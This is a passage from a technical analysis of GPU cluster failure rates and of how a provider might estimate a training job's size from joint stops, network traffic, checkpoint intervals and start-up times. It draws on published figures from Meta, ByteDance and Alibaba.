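Kokolis and colleagues found 24 lemon nodes on RSC-1, or 1.2% of its nodes, and 16 on RSC-2. The 24 on RSC-1 affected 13% of daily jobs. GPUs were the most common root cause (28.2%), followed by the servers' main memory (20.5%) and PCIe (15.4%). They report that lemon detection cut the failure rate of jobs on at least 512 GPUs from 14% to 4%, though the driver fix and other repairs in the same year may have contributed. A cluster's base failure rate therefore depends partly on how quickly its operator removes bad nodes.

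### What happens to the simple model

Multiplying the number of nodes by one failure rate assumes that all nodes are equally reliable. If they are not, a job's expected interruption rate is the sum of its nodes' individual rates. The difference matters little for a large job, because its share of bad nodes is about the same as the cluster's, but a small job's rate depends on which nodes it happens to get.

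Suppose a cluster has 1,000 nodes with an average rate of 5 failures per 1,000 node-days. Twelve are lemons, each with a rate of 200, or one failure every five days. The other 988 must then have a rate of 2.6. An observer who knows only the average would estimate the size of a 100-node job as follows:

| Lemons in the job | Failures per day | Estimated nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 53 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 92 |
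| 2 | 0.66 | 132 |

If the scheduler picks the 100 nodes at random, the job has a 28% chance of containing no lemon nodes, which would make it look about half its real size.

The simple model also assumes that interruptions are independent. In one case on Meta's clusters, a job on 1,024 GPUs failed because of a node and then restarted 35 times. At RSC-1's average rate, a job of that size would take 42 days to fail 35 times. The restarts also took GPUs from lower-priority jobs, which caused 548 further interruptions on nodes that had no fault.

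Problems with shared equipment can stop many unrelated jobs at once. Delta had eight system-wide outages over the study period, none caused by a GPU error. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

A count of interruptions is less informative when several share a cause. If 20 interruptions have 20 separate causes, the random uncertainty is about 1 ÷ √20, or 22%. If five causes produced four interruptions each, the uncertainty is about 1 ÷ √5, or 45%. An observer would have to recognize the repeats to know which figure applies.

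### Base rates for an analyst

The table below brings the rates together. Delta's nodes mostly have four GPUs and all the others have eight.

| Cluster | Chip | Period | What counts as a failure | Per 1,000 node-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta RSC-1 | A100 | 11 months | Job on more than 128 GPUs fails with a node failure or serious health alert | 6.50 |
| Meta RSC-1, best and worst 30 days | A100 | 30 days each | Job failure attributed to infrastructure | About 2.5 and 17.5 |
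| Meta RSC-2 | A100 | 11 months | Same as the 11-month figure for RSC-1 | 2.34 |
| Delta | A100 | 895 days | Critical error in the log | 156 |
| Delta | H100 | 146 days | Critical error in the log | 82 |
| Delta | A40 and A100 | 855 days | Job fails within 20 seconds of a GPU error | 25 |
| Delta | A40 and A100 | 855 days | Same, without jobs that encountered Xid 31 | 3.2 |
| Korean cluster | B200 | 55 days | GPU failure that an Xid identifies | 2.9 |
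| Korean cluster | B200 | 55 days | Downtime | 4.0 |
| Korean cluster | B200 | 55 days | Failure event in hardware monitoring | 4.9 |
| Korean cluster | B200 | 55 days | Failure of one node at one time | 6.1 |
| Korean cluster | B200 | 55 days | Abnormal end of the training program | 7.0 |

Excluding raw error counts and Xid 31 cases, the averages for whole periods range from 2.3 to 7.0. Including the large single runs at Meta and ByteDance lowers the bottom of the range to 1.4, the figure for one ByteDance job without its manual restarts.

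For a large job on eight-GPU servers, an analyst who knows nothing else about the cluster should therefore assume 1.5 to 7 unplanned interruptions per 1,000 node-days, averaged over several months. For a single month, the upper limit should be about 18. The rate for jobs on 1,000 GPUs or fewer can exceed 20 when it includes programming errors and manual restarts. A provider that knows the sizes of enough other jobs on the same cluster can narrow the range by calculating their interruption rate for the same month, which already includes the effects of any driver bug, new health check or bad link.

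## Does stopping together show that machines run one job?

Working out a job's size from faults can still be useful to a provider that knows how many nodes each customer rents. Rental records set only an upper limit on a job's size, and they do not show whether nodes rented under several accounts work together. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem on a training platform that serves many customers. The platform's engineers could see which machines each customer had rented, but not which machines belonged to the same job.

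An observer with only fault and interruption records would have to infer which nodes share a job from which ones stop together. No one seems to have published a test of how often that inference is right, so the calculations below combine published failure rates with an invented example.

### From the fault to the restart

Suppose a job runs on 256 nodes, or 2,048 GPUs, and a GPU on node 117 fails. The other GPUs reach the next collective operation and wait. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a stall can spread through a whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds. ByteDance's monitoring system, also called Mycroft, watches at most ten GPUs per job, even when the job uses tens of thousands, because a stall anywhere soon reaches those GPUs.

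The error logs may show nothing at this stage. In one case at ByteDance, a GPU became defective during training and all GPUs got stuck almost simultaneously, without an error message on any machine. The job failed ten minutes later, when NCCL timed out. Nothing in the logs identified the faulty machine, and engineers reproduced the fault only after more than six hours of test training.

The wait can be much shorter or longer than that. Wan and colleagues put PyTorch's default timeout at about ten minutes, but also mention NCCL timeouts of 30 or 60 minutes. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Alibaba's network, a connection failure of more than four seconds makes a collective operation time out. An operator with good health checks does not have to wait for a timeout. ByteDance checks for lost GPUs every ten seconds and for crashed network cards every 30, and can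 stop the job as soon as a check identifies the bad machine.

For the invented job, with a ten-minute timeout, the records might look like this:

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | GPU on node 117 fails | PCIe fault in the management controller; Xid 79 in the node's kernel log |
| 14:02:11 | The other 255 nodes wait | Traffic between nodes stops; power use changes on all of them |
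| 14:02–14:12 | The wait continues | No new errors; no traffic |
| 14:12 | Timeout fires and the programs exit | Xid 45 on many nodes; GPU power falls to idle |
| 14:14 | A spare replaces node 117 | Replacement request or scheduler record |
| 14:20 | Job restarts | Traffic and power rise on 255 old nodes and one new one |

The provider holds the switch, power and management controller records, while the Xid lines often stay with the customer.

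Meta's account of Llama 3 reports power swings of tens of megawatts across a data center when tens of thousands of GPUs start, stop or wait at the same time. The invented job is smaller, and its GPUs draw up to 1.4 megawatts in total if each draws at most 700 watts, as an H100 does. Meta's swings also occurred while GPUs waited for a checkpoint, so a brief dip in power on many nodes does not prove that a job stopped. An observer would need to see the dip last for minutes, or see the traffic stop as well.

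ByteDance keeps standby machines ready to replace failed ones, while the other machines stay in the job. Wan and colleagues report that failures usually affect a single node, and they calculate that four standbys are enough for a job on 1,024 machines in 99% of cases. If 255 of the 256 nodes that stopped start exchanging data again a few minutes later, along with a previously idle node, the observer has a second reason to think that they run the same job.

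### Could it be a coincidence?

Assume instead that the 256 nodes run 256 unrelated jobs, and that each node fails at the rate of Meta's RSC-1 cluster, 6.5 times per 1,000 days. The chance that a particular node fails within a given 15 minutes is:

6.5 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 96 = 0.000068, or about 1 in 15,000

A day has 96 periods of 15 minutes. The chance that all 255 other nodes fail in the same 15 minutes as node 117 is 0.000068 to the power of 255, a decimal with more than a thousand zeros before the first nonzero digit.

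That calculation is too favorable, because jobs also stop when they finish. On Alibaba's container service, about half of the containers in tasks of up to 256 containers last less than an hour. Suppose that every node runs short jobs that end at random, once an hour on average. The chance that a node stops in a given 15 minutes is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. The chance that 255 nodes all stop in those 15 minutes is still negligible, at about 1 in 10^167.

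A small group of nodes can stop together by coincidence. With hour-long jobs, a second node would stop within the same 15 minutes 22% of the time. The observer must also choose the group before seeing which nodes stop, for example by taking all the nodes under one account or the set that stopped together last time. In a cluster of 1,000 such nodes, about 221 stop in any 15 minutes, and someone who grouped them afterward could mistake them for one large job.

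Ruling out coincidence shows only that the 256 stops had a common cause, which could be a shared job or a storage failure. It often takes a series of joint stops to tell which.

At RSC-1's rate, a job on 256 nodes fails 1.7 times a day, so the observer would see five failures in about three days. At the rate of RSC-2, Meta's more reliable cluster, five would take a little over eight days. Suppose instead that the nodes don't share a job, and that some outage stops all 256 of them once a month on average. The chance of at least one such outage in three days is about 10%, so a single joint stop is weak evidence against this explanation. The chance of five or more in that time is less than one in ten million.

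This calculation assumes that outages are independent, but a faulty switch or storage server may fail five times in a week. If the stops instead begin with faults on nodes 117, 8, 203, 64 and 151, no single broken part caused them all. A broken GPU in one server normally doesn't affect a server elsewhere in the building unless software connects the two. If the 256 nodes had been running two separate 128-node jobs, each of these faults would have stopped only half the nodes.

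Five stops that all begin on node 117 are weaker evidence of a single job. Node 117 could be a "lemon" node in a large job, but it could also run a service that many separate jobs need, such as the customer's scheduler or a file server, and its failure might stop them all. Stops that begin on different nodes are harder to explain this way, because unrelated jobs are unlikely to all depend on each of the 256 nodes. If a single job runs on 256 equally reliable nodes, five failures would start on five different nodes 96% of the time.

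The same five stops would connect the nodes even if half of them were on a second customer's account. But if the stops affect only some of the 256 nodes, the observer cannot conclude that the rest run a different job, because some jobs let one replica restart while the others continue.

### Other causes of joint stops

The main alternatives leave different traces:

| Cause | Nodes that stop | Fault record | What happens next |
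|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of one node in a shared job | The same set each time | Usually on one node, which varies | The set restarts with that node exchanged |
| Switch failure | Nodes on that switch, and any jobs that include them | On the switch, or on many links at once | Nodes return when the switch is repaired or bypassed |
| Power failure | Servers on the same supply, whoever rents them | In the power system | Servers boot again |
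| Storage failure | Nodes of many jobs, often minutes apart | In the storage system | Jobs restart, mostly on the same nodes |
| Driver update | The nodes that someone chose to update | None, or a maintenance record | The same nodes return with a new driver |
| Preemption | Nodes that the scheduler wants for another job | None on the stopped nodes | The nodes start different work at once |

The network layout helps to test whether a switch failure alone explains why machines stopped together. In Meta's research clusters, as Kokolis and colleagues describe them, each rack has two servers and ten racks form a pod. GPUs in the same position on a pod's 20 servers connect through the same lower-level switch, and traffic between pods passes through a further layer of switches. A set of 256 servers fills at least 13 pods, so the failure of one lower-level switch cannot directly disconnect more than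 20 of them. If all 256 stop anyway, something must connect the other 236 to the affected pod, and a shared job would do that. A lower-level switch failure can therefore be evidence that the servers were running one large job.

The observer should also look at neighboring nodes outside the set that share its switch or power supply. If they kept working, a failure of that equipment is a poor explanation, because it should have affected them too.

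This test doesn't work well for small jobs. Meta's scheduler tries to place a job's nodes close together, so a 16-node job may sit entirely within one pod. If all 16 nodes stop together, a switch failure would explain it as well as a shared job would. In a simulation of rare large failures, ByteDance assumed that a failed switch takes out 32 machines, though the number varies with the network's design. For jobs of a few dozen nodes or fewer, an observer needs the switch's records, or several stops that begin on different nodes, to tell the two apart.

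A failure in shared storage or in a switch higher up in the network can affect far more machines. A storage failure usually reaches several customers, but it stops each program only when that program next needs to read or save data. The stops should therefore be more spread out than in a single job, where everything waits after less than a second. But Meta's research clusters run health checks every five minutes. A node that has lost its connection to storage fails a severe check, and the scheduler immediately restarts every job on it. A cluster-wide storage failure could therefore end many unrelated jobs within five minutes.

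Driver updates and other deliberate stops are harder to exclude when the customer makes them. A company could run 16 separate jobs on 256 nodes and stop them all with one command to install a new driver. The provider would see every node stop at once, without a fault, and later start again. It would see much the same pattern if engineers stopped a single job to change its code. Even many such stops would not settle the question, because a customer can update all its nodes every week. Only a stop that starts with a hardware fault shows whether the other nodes stop when nobody intends them to.

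### Meta's preemption cascade

Preemption is the most misleading alternative, because a real failure can trigger it. When a high-priority job needs nodes and none are free, the scheduler stops lower-priority jobs. On RSC-1, 10% of jobs ended this way, while infrastructure failures affected only 0.2%.

The 1,024-GPU job at Meta that restarted 35 times shows how this could mislead an observer. The 548 preemptions it caused affected more than 7,000 GPUs in total. Averaged over the 35 restarts:

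548 preemptions ÷ 35 = about 16 jobs stopped per restart

7,000 GPUs ÷ 35 = 200 GPUs, or the equivalent of 25 nodes

The large job used 128 nodes. An observer who grouped everything that stopped within a few minutes would count at least 153, about 20% too many. The estimate would also seem correct after the restart, because the extra nodes would start exchanging data with the rest of the job.

The order of events separates the two groups. The large job's nodes stop first, after a fault on one of them. The preempted nodes keep running until the scheduler takes them, have no fault, and switch to new work without a pause for repairs. The set of preempted nodes also changes from one restart to the next. Meta's scheduler can't preempt a job until it has run for two hours, so if the large job fails again after 30 minutes, the scheduler can't take nodes from a job that started in the meantime.

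On a cluster like Meta's, the large job may also return on a different set of nodes, because the scheduler allocates nodes again after each failure. The observer then loses the strongest sign that machines share a job, which is that nearly the same set returns together. A customer that rents 256 nodes for itself and keeps a few spares is much easier to follow. A provider that runs the scheduler can read the scheduler's records instead.

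### Which node failed first?

The argument from different starting nodes requires the observer to identify those nodes. The order in which traffic stops does little to help a provider do this. Liu and colleagues report that Alibaba's production monitoring measures traffic once a second, but a stall can reach every node in less than half a second.

Mycroft can detect the order in which GPUs stop because it records the progress of each collective operation from inside NCCL, about every 100 milliseconds. In a test on 32 GPUs, Deng and colleagues shut down one network card. The affected GPU stopped shortly before the others in its group, and Mycroft identified it. NVIDIA's profiling tool Nsight, which records when each operation on a GPU starts and ends, showed no difference between the GPUs because the interrupted operation left no record on any of them.

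From outside, the best clues to where a stop began are a hardware fault on one node just before it and the replacement of that node afterwards. They are most convincing when they agree, but either can be missing or misleading. A program that hangs may leave no hardware fault in the logs, and an operator may replace several nodes to be safe. After one hang, ByteDance removed six machines at once and found, after several days of testing, that two had defective GPUs. In that case, the replacements would narrow the starting point to six nodes out of perhaps a thousand, which is still precise enough to show that successive stops began in different places.

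### How long should the time window be?

Kokolis and colleagues link a fault to a failed job using a window from ten minutes before the job's end to five minutes after. The window is longer before the end because the fault comes before the stop. It also has to extend past the end because a check that runs every five minutes may detect the fault only after the job has ended. Meta tuned its checks so that fewer than 1% of successfully completed jobs had a failed check, which limits accidental matches. But most of those jobs were small, and a job on 256 nodes has many more chances of an unrelated alert.

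Meta's ten-minute window is not always long enough. If a GPU fails and the job's timeout is 30 minutes, the fault falls 20 minutes outside the window. An observer with traffic data can avoid this problem by measuring from when traffic stopped instead of when the programs exited.

Meta's rule connects a fault to a job whose nodes are already known. Finding out which nodes belong together requires a much shorter window, because a long one includes too many unrelated nodes. In the cluster of 1,000 nodes with hour-long jobs, about 221 nodes stop by chance in 15 minutes, 17 in one minute and three in ten seconds. RSC-1 is less extreme. Its users submit about 7,200 jobs a day, so if jobs end as often as they start, about 75 end in an average 15 minutes. More than 90% of jobs use less than one full server, so at most seven or eight of those 75 use at least one full server.

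The right length depends on the record:

- Traffic should stop on all nodes within a second or two, so a window of ten seconds is generous.
- Program exits may spread over a longer period, because GPUs can reach their timeouts at different moments and some programs take longer to shut down. A minute or two is a reasonable starting point.
- Records of when containers or virtual machines start and end need up to ten minutes. Liu and colleagues found that most tasks take a couple of minutes to start all their containers, and that the slowest container can take ten. Deletion times are similar.

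These figures are estimates for a single synchronous job and need to be checked against jobs of known size on the same cluster. An observer with only container records has to use a long window, and needs more repeated stops to compensate.

### Finding jobs from network traffic

A provider that records network traffic can skip most of this reasoning. GPUs normally exchange data only with others in the same job, so the provider can see directly from the traffic which nodes work together. LLMPrism, which Jiang, Ren and colleagues built, needs only one minute of data to do this, and no machine has to fail.

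Its input comes from network switches, which copy part of the passing traffic to a separate server. Each record contains the source and destination of a transfer, its start time, duration and size, and the switches it passed through. Suppose a job runs on nodes A, B and C. LLMPrism finds the job in two steps:

1. Put any two GPUs that exchange data into the same cluster. If GPU 1 on node A sends data to GPU 1 on node B, which sends data to GPU 1 on node C, all three form a cluster. The GPUs numbered 2 form another, and so on up to 8.
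2. Merge clusters that cover exactly the same nodes. The GPUs inside a node exchange data over internal links that the switches cannot see, so nothing has connected the eight clusters so far. All eight cover nodes A, B and C, and LLMPrism merges them into one job with 24 GPUs.

LLMPrism then infers whether the job divides its work among replicas (data parallelism), among groups of GPUs that each hold some of the model's layers and pass their results to the next group (pipeline parallelism), or both. Pipeline transfers between two GPUs usually all have the same size, while gradient exchanges involve transfers of several sizes. LLMPrism splits the traffic into training steps at long gaps, then counts the different sizes in each step. It also corrects mistakes by applying the rule that if GPU 1 shares gradients with GPU 2, and GPU 2 with GPU 3, all three belong to the same data-parallel group.

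Jiang and colleagues report that LLMPrism recognized both jobs and their parallelism with 100% accuracy. The job result comes from one internal cluster with 2,880 GPUs, where LLMPrism found 19 jobs and the researchers checked them by hand with the users. If we treat the 19 jobs as independent trials, the true accuracy could be as low as 85%, at 95% confidence. The parallelism result comes from five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, and covers only how well LLMPrism distinguishes data-parallel pairs from pipeline-parallel pairs. Without the correction rule, accuracy was 96% with one minute of data and 99.6% with ten.

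All these jobs belonged to internal users, because the researchers had no access to outside customers' settings. The method could also make errors that such a test might not reveal. If two jobs each used four GPUs on the same three nodes, step 2 would merge them into one. A single stray transfer between two jobs would also merge them in step 1. A job whose parts exchange data less than once a minute could look like several jobs. A job on a single node would not appear at all, since it sends nothing to other nodes.

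SkeletonHunter, which Liu and colleagues built for Alibaba Cloud, is a less direct comparison. It looks for network failures in a service with more than 40,000 GPUs, where customers run training in containers. Alibaba Cloud creates the containers for each task, so it already knows which ones belong together. But it doesn't know how the job is parallelized, which SkeletonHunter needs to test only the network paths that the job uses.

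SkeletonHunter infers how a job is divided among its GPUs from the timing of their network traffic. Each network card is busy when the replicas exchange gradients and quieter in between. Cards that serve the same part of the model in different replicas have similar traffic patterns, so SkeletonHunter breaks each card's traffic down into frequencies and groups the cards that match. It looks for groups of nearly equal size and never puts two cards from the same server in one group. If a job with 512 GPUs and 512 cards produces 64 groups of eight, it has eight replicas with 64 GPUs each. Small delays between the groups show the order of the pipeline stages.

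Liu and colleagues report that SkeletonHunter found network failures with 98.2% precision (the share of its alarms that were real) and 99.3% recall (the share of real failures it found), and located them with 95.7% accuracy. They do not report how often it inferred the parallelism correctly, so these figures cannot be compared with LLMPrism's 100%. They warn that the inference may fail when a customer is only debugging a program or uses a new form of parallelism.

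Neither system was tested on a job spread over several accounts. LLMPrism's method does not use account names, so it should link nodes from different accounts if they exchange data and the provider analyzes their traffic together. Such jobs may be rare on Alibaba's container service, because the network isolates each customer's traffic and a job split between two accounts would have no ordinary way to exchange gradients.

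Traffic records, where they exist, are clearly better evidence than joint stops. They cover jobs that never fail, and they take a minute to collect instead of several days. Joint stops are mainly useful when the provider did not record which machines communicated with each other, or no longer has that data, but kept its fault, power and replacement records.

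## How well do interruptions measure the size of a job?

An observer can measure a job's size by counting the nodes that stop together, but only if they can see all of them. Someone who sees just part of the job, or only a list of its restart times, has to estimate its size from how often it stops. With a month of records, that estimate can easily be two or three times too high or too low.

### From a count to a size

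Suppose every node fails at the same rate r, and one node's failure does not make another's more likely. The chance that a given node still works after t days is e^(−rt). A synchronous job on N nodes runs only while all N of them work, and the chance of that is e^(−rt) multiplied by itself N times, or e^(−Nrt). The job therefore fails like a single machine with a failure rate of N × r, and its mean time to failure is:

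MTTF = 1 ÷ (N × r)

In T days of running, the job should have N × r × T interruptions on average. An observer who counts k interruptions can turn this around:

N = k ÷ (r × T)

If a job is interrupted 13 times in ten days on a cluster with 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, its estimated size is 13 ÷ (0.0065 × 10) = 200 nodes.

Estimating a job's size from its interruptions only works if the interruptions are independent. Otherwise, a small job that keeps crashing on one bad node will look like a large job. The interruption rate per GPU also has to stay constant over time and be the same for small and large jobs. The count has to include the same kinds of stops as the rate. Meta's rates for its research clusters cover infrastructure failures, so an observer who uses them has to leave programming errors and deliberate restarts out of the count.

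It is hard to tell from outside whether an infrastructure failure caused a restart. *BootSeer*, a ByteDance paper on slow job starts (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025), describes a job on 4,864 GPUs (608 nodes) that had 26 full start-ups in 21 hours. At 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, infrastructure would account for only three or four of them. Estimating the job's size from all 26 at that rate gives about 4,600 nodes, 7.5 times the real number. Ten of the start-ups were for debugging, and leaving them out still gives 2,800 nodes. Some of the other 16 may have followed changes to the job's settings, which also require a full start-up on ByteDance's platform.

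### Meta's test and a number that doesn't fit

Kokolis and colleagues tested the MTTF formula on Meta's research clusters. They calculated r for each cluster from all jobs on more than 128 GPUs, then compared predicted and observed MTTF for jobs on up to 4,096 GPUs. The two matched well for jobs on more than 32 GPUs. Smaller jobs were less regular, partly because related jobs sometimes caused several node failures.

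*SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, cites this result as empirical confirmation that the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. The result is good evidence for that relationship when averaged over many jobs and 11 months, but weaker evidence that the formula can be used to infer a single job's size, because Meta calculated r from many of the same jobs whose MTTF it then predicted.

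Kokolis and colleagues also project the MTTF for jobs larger than any they observed: 1.8 hours on 16,384 GPUs and 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes, on 131,072. Both figures follow from the rate of 6.5 per 1,000 node-days on RSC-1, the less reliable of the two clusters. For the smaller of the two jobs:

16,384 GPUs ÷ 8 = 2,048 nodes

2,048 nodes × 0.0065 = 13.3 failures per day

24 hours ÷ 13.3 = 1.8 hours

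The same calculation for 1,024 GPUs (128 nodes) gives 0.83 failures per day and an MTTF of 28.8 hours, but the paper's text gives 7.9 hours. The RSC-1 line in the accompanying figure uses the rate of 6.5, so it must pass through 28.8 hours at 1,024 GPUs, and 7.9 hours would be far below it. According to the text, the observations closely match this line for jobs on 4 to 512 servers.

The 7.9-hour figure may be for a different job size. The line reaches that value at about 3,700 GPUs, and elsewhere Kokolis and colleagues give an MTTF of around 10 hours for jobs on about 4,000 GPUs. If 7.9 hours were correct for jobs a quarter of that size, the larger jobs would run longer between failures, which makes no sense.

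CoreWeave's *Why Distributed Training Fails at Scale* and Nebius' *Fault-tolerant training* both repeat the mean time to failure of 7.9 hours at 1,024 GPUs, alongside 1.8 hours at 16,384. CoreWeave uses the pair to illustrate the inverse relationship between time to failure and number of GPUs. But if the two were inversely proportional, 7.9 hours at 1,024 GPUs would fall to about 30 minutes at 16,384, not 1.8 hours. In his notes on the paper by Kokolis and colleagues, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood calculates from the 7.9 hours that a single node should fail every 42.1 days, whereas the fitted rate implies 154 days. An observer who relied on the 7.9 hours would assume 24 failures per 1,000 node-days and estimate jobs on RSC-1 at about a quarter of their real size.

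Projections from the RSC-1 failure rate have had mixed results for larger jobs. The rate predicts an interruption every 1.8 hours for Meta's Llama 3 job on 16,384 GPUs, but the job had an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. For 100,000 GPUs, it predicts a failure every 17.7 minutes, very close to the 18 minutes that Salpekar and colleagues report for a job of that size. It is unclear whether they measured that interval. The match may be a coincidence, or Meta may have projected the figure from RSC-1, its older research cluster. If it was projected, the figure would not show that nodes fail more often in very large jobs.

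If Meta did measure the 18 minutes, the assumption of a constant rate is badly wrong at this size. An observer who used the rate of 2.3 from Meta's 32,000-GPU job and saw a failure every 18 minutes would estimate 278,000 GPUs instead of 100,000.

### Twenty interruptions in 30 days

Suppose an observer counts only infrastructure failures and finds that they stopped a job 20 times in 30 days. That count is partly due to chance. If failures are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% confidence interval for the job's true average over 30 days is 12.2 to 30.9 failures. The failure rate, r, is also uncertain. If the cluster could resemble either of Meta's research clusters, r is between 2.3 and 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days.

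| Interruptions in 30 days | Size if r = 6.5 | Size if r = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.2 (lower limit) | 63 nodes, 500 GPUs | 177 nodes, 1,410 GPUs |
| 20 (observed) | 103 nodes, 820 GPUs | 290 nodes, 2,320 GPUs |
| 30.9 (upper limit) | 158 nodes, 1,270 GPUs | 448 nodes, 3,580 GPUs |

The job could therefore have anywhere from 500 to 3,600 GPUs. After a month, the limits for the count differ by a factor of 2.5 and those for the rate by a factor of 2.8, so the two uncertainties are about equally large. In the first week or so, chance variation in the count matters more, because with only five interruptions its limits differ by a factor of seven.

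Longer observation reduces the uncertainty in the count. If the job ran for four months and stopped 80 times, the factor would fall to 1.6 and the range would narrow to 650–2,900 GPUs. But even unlimited observation would leave a range of 820–2,300, because an observer cannot tell from the count alone whether nodes on this cluster fail 2.3 or 6.5 times per 1,000 node-days.

An observer who knows nothing about the cluster should use the wider range of published rates, from 1.5 to about 18 for a single month. The same 20 interruptions would then fit any job from 180 to 5,500 GPUs. In this case, waiting also reduces uncertainty about the rate, because bad months average out.

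The job may also change during a long observation. Meta's research clusters limit each job to seven days, so 30 days of training would require at least five jobs in a row, which the observer has to recognize as one run. If the customer adds nodes halfway through, the formula gives only an average size.

A provider can avoid the problem of the unknown rate by comparing the job with others on the same cluster. Suppose other jobs, which together used 500 nodes, had 60 infrastructure failures in the same month. If their nodes were equally reliable, r cancels out:

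500 nodes × 20 ÷ 60 = 167 nodes, or about 1,300 GPUs

Because both counts are subject to chance, the 95% range is roughly 800 to 2,200 GPUs. This is much narrower than the range of 500 to 3,600 from the same 20 interruptions, and it narrows further with longer observation. The comparison also accounts for any driver bug or bad switch that affected all the jobs equally that month.

### Six jobs of known size

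Nobody seems to have published a test of this estimate on customers' jobs, but the interruption counts for well-known training runs allow a rough test. The table gives estimates for six jobs, using the same method as the example, with r between 2.3 and 6.5 and a 95% interval for the count. Some of the counts include software errors and manual restarts, because an observer might be able to see that a job stopped but not why.

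| Job | Interruptions | Estimated GPUs | Actual GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstage, Solar Open | 23 in 55 days | 330–2,200 | 480 |
| Meta, OPT | 40 in 14 days | 2,500–13,500 | 992 |
| ByteDance, small job | 27 in 10 days | 2,200–13,700 | 1,000 |
| ByteDance, dense model | 175 in 90 days | 2,100–7,800 | 9,600 |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 125 in 30 days | 4,300–17,300 | 9,600 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 419 in 54 days | 8,700–29,700 | 16,384 |

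Only three of the six actual job sizes fall within the estimated ranges, although the ranges are very wide. The method overestimates the sizes of the OPT job and ByteDance's small job by at least a factor of two, probably because software errors and manual restarts made up much of the interruption count. It underestimates the size of the job for ByteDance's dense model, whose nodes were unusually reliable.

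The two ByteDance jobs, each on 9,600 GPUs, are the worst case for measuring size by interruptions. The mixture-of-experts job stopped more than twice as often per day as the other, so someone comparing their interruption rates would wrongly conclude that it was more than twice as large.

The estimates still rank the jobs to some extent. Of the two Meta jobs, for example, OPT had 2.9 interruptions a day and Llama 3 had 7.8. But Llama 3's rate was less than three times OPT's, although it used 16.5 times as many GPUs.

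### What the checkpoint interval reveals

A customer who expects frequent failures should save checkpoints often, so the interval between checkpoints may also indicate a job's size. A provider can sometimes observe it as regular bursts of writing to storage. Epoch AI derives the best interval from the two ways in which a job loses time. If the job pauses for a time w to write each checkpoint and does so at intervals of t, it spends a fraction w ÷ t of its time writing. When it fails, it loses half an interval of work on average, and it fails N × r times a day. The total fraction of time lost is:

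L = w ÷ t + N × r × t ÷ 2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The loss is smallest where the slope of L is zero:

−w ÷ t² + N × r ÷ 2 = 0, so t = √(2 × w ÷ (N × r))

This is the Young/Daly rule, with the MTTF written as 1 ÷ (N × r). Solving it for N gives:

N = 2 × w ÷ (r × t²)

If a job saves a checkpoint every hour and each one takes five minutes to write, w is 0.00347 days and t is 0.0417 days. At 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, the formula gives about 615 nodes. Unlike the interruption count, this estimate is available on the first day, before anything has failed.

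Customers have little reason to choose exactly the best checkpoint interval, which weakens the estimate. For this 615-node job, the best interval is one hour, which wastes 16.7% of the job's time. Saving every 30 minutes or every two hours wastes 20.8%, a difference the customer might not notice or care about. But the estimated node count is inversely proportional to the square of the interval, so the observer would estimate about 2,460 nodes from the 30-minute interval and 154 from the two-hour one.

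Rounding makes this worse. If customers choose among 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, one hour is the closest choice when the best interval is between about 42 and 85 minutes. If a checkpoint takes five minutes to write, jobs from roughly 310 to 1,230 nodes would all use one hour. Many customers probably don't calculate an interval. Kokolis and colleagues found that hourly checkpoints were typical for the larger jobs on Meta's research clusters, whatever the formula would have recommended for each.

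The Solar Open job, for example, saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, three times the best interval that Lablup calculated for an 18-second write. At the cluster's rate of 7.0 interruptions per 1,000 node-days, the formula gives seven nodes instead of 60, because squaring the interval turns the threefold gap into an almost ninefold error. Epoch AI's figures for Llama 3, a best interval of four minutes with writes of 2.5 seconds, cannot provide another test because Epoch AI calculated the interval from the known number of GPUs and failures. Working backward would only return the same number of GPUs.

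The observer may also measure the wrong writing time. The formula uses how long training pauses for each save. With background saving, as in ByteDance's MegaScale system, that pause is much shorter than the transfer to storage. If the five minutes of storage traffic in the example followed a pause of only five seconds, the estimate would fall from 615 nodes to 10. Lockwood points out that if saving took no training time, a job might as well save continuously, and the interval between saves would then contain no information about failures.

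Even a customer who calculates carefully may use another formula. *SPARe* cites one for jobs in which restarting takes up more time than repeating lost work:

t = w + √(w² + 2 × w × (MTTF + R))

where R is the time needed to restart. For the same hourly checkpoint and five-minute write, with a ten-minute restart, this implies an MTTF of 4.8 hours instead of six and a job of about 760 nodes. Compared with the other errors, the choice of formula hardly matters.

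### What start-up time reveals

Larger jobs also take longer to start, because more GPUs have to find each other and set up their connections. Salpekar and colleagues found that NCCL setup took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, almost 12 times as long for a job only six times as large. On a simple curve through these two points, 60 seconds would correspond to about 40,000 GPUs. However, Salpekar and colleagues note that tests of this size are too expensive to repeat often enough to filter out random variation.

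*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), another Meta paper, explains why setup time grows faster than the job. In standard NCCL, each process has to contact the first one in turn. NCCL also works out the network's topology, a calculation that grows with the square of the number of GPUs. Setup takes over four minutes on 96,000 GPUs. Meta's modified version replaces these procedures and creates the main communication group up to 11 times as fast.

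The software may affect setup time more than the size of the job does. *TrainMover* reports a setup time of about 50 seconds for just 64 GPUs. *FlashBoot* (2026), a paper on loading models quickly, measured 11.9 seconds for one part of the setup with 20 processes. The table compares these figures with those from ByteDance and Meta, though they don't all cover exactly the same steps.

| Source | GPUs | Setup time |
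|---|---|---|
| *FlashBoot* | 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| *TrainMover* | 64 | About 50 seconds |
| Jiang and colleagues, before changes | 2,048 | 1,047 seconds |
| Jiang and colleagues, after changes | 2,048 | Under 5 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | 11,520 | 6.7 seconds |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 16,000 | 17 seconds |
| *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, standard NCCL | 96,000 | Over 4 minutes |
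| Salpekar and colleagues | 98,000 | About 200 seconds |

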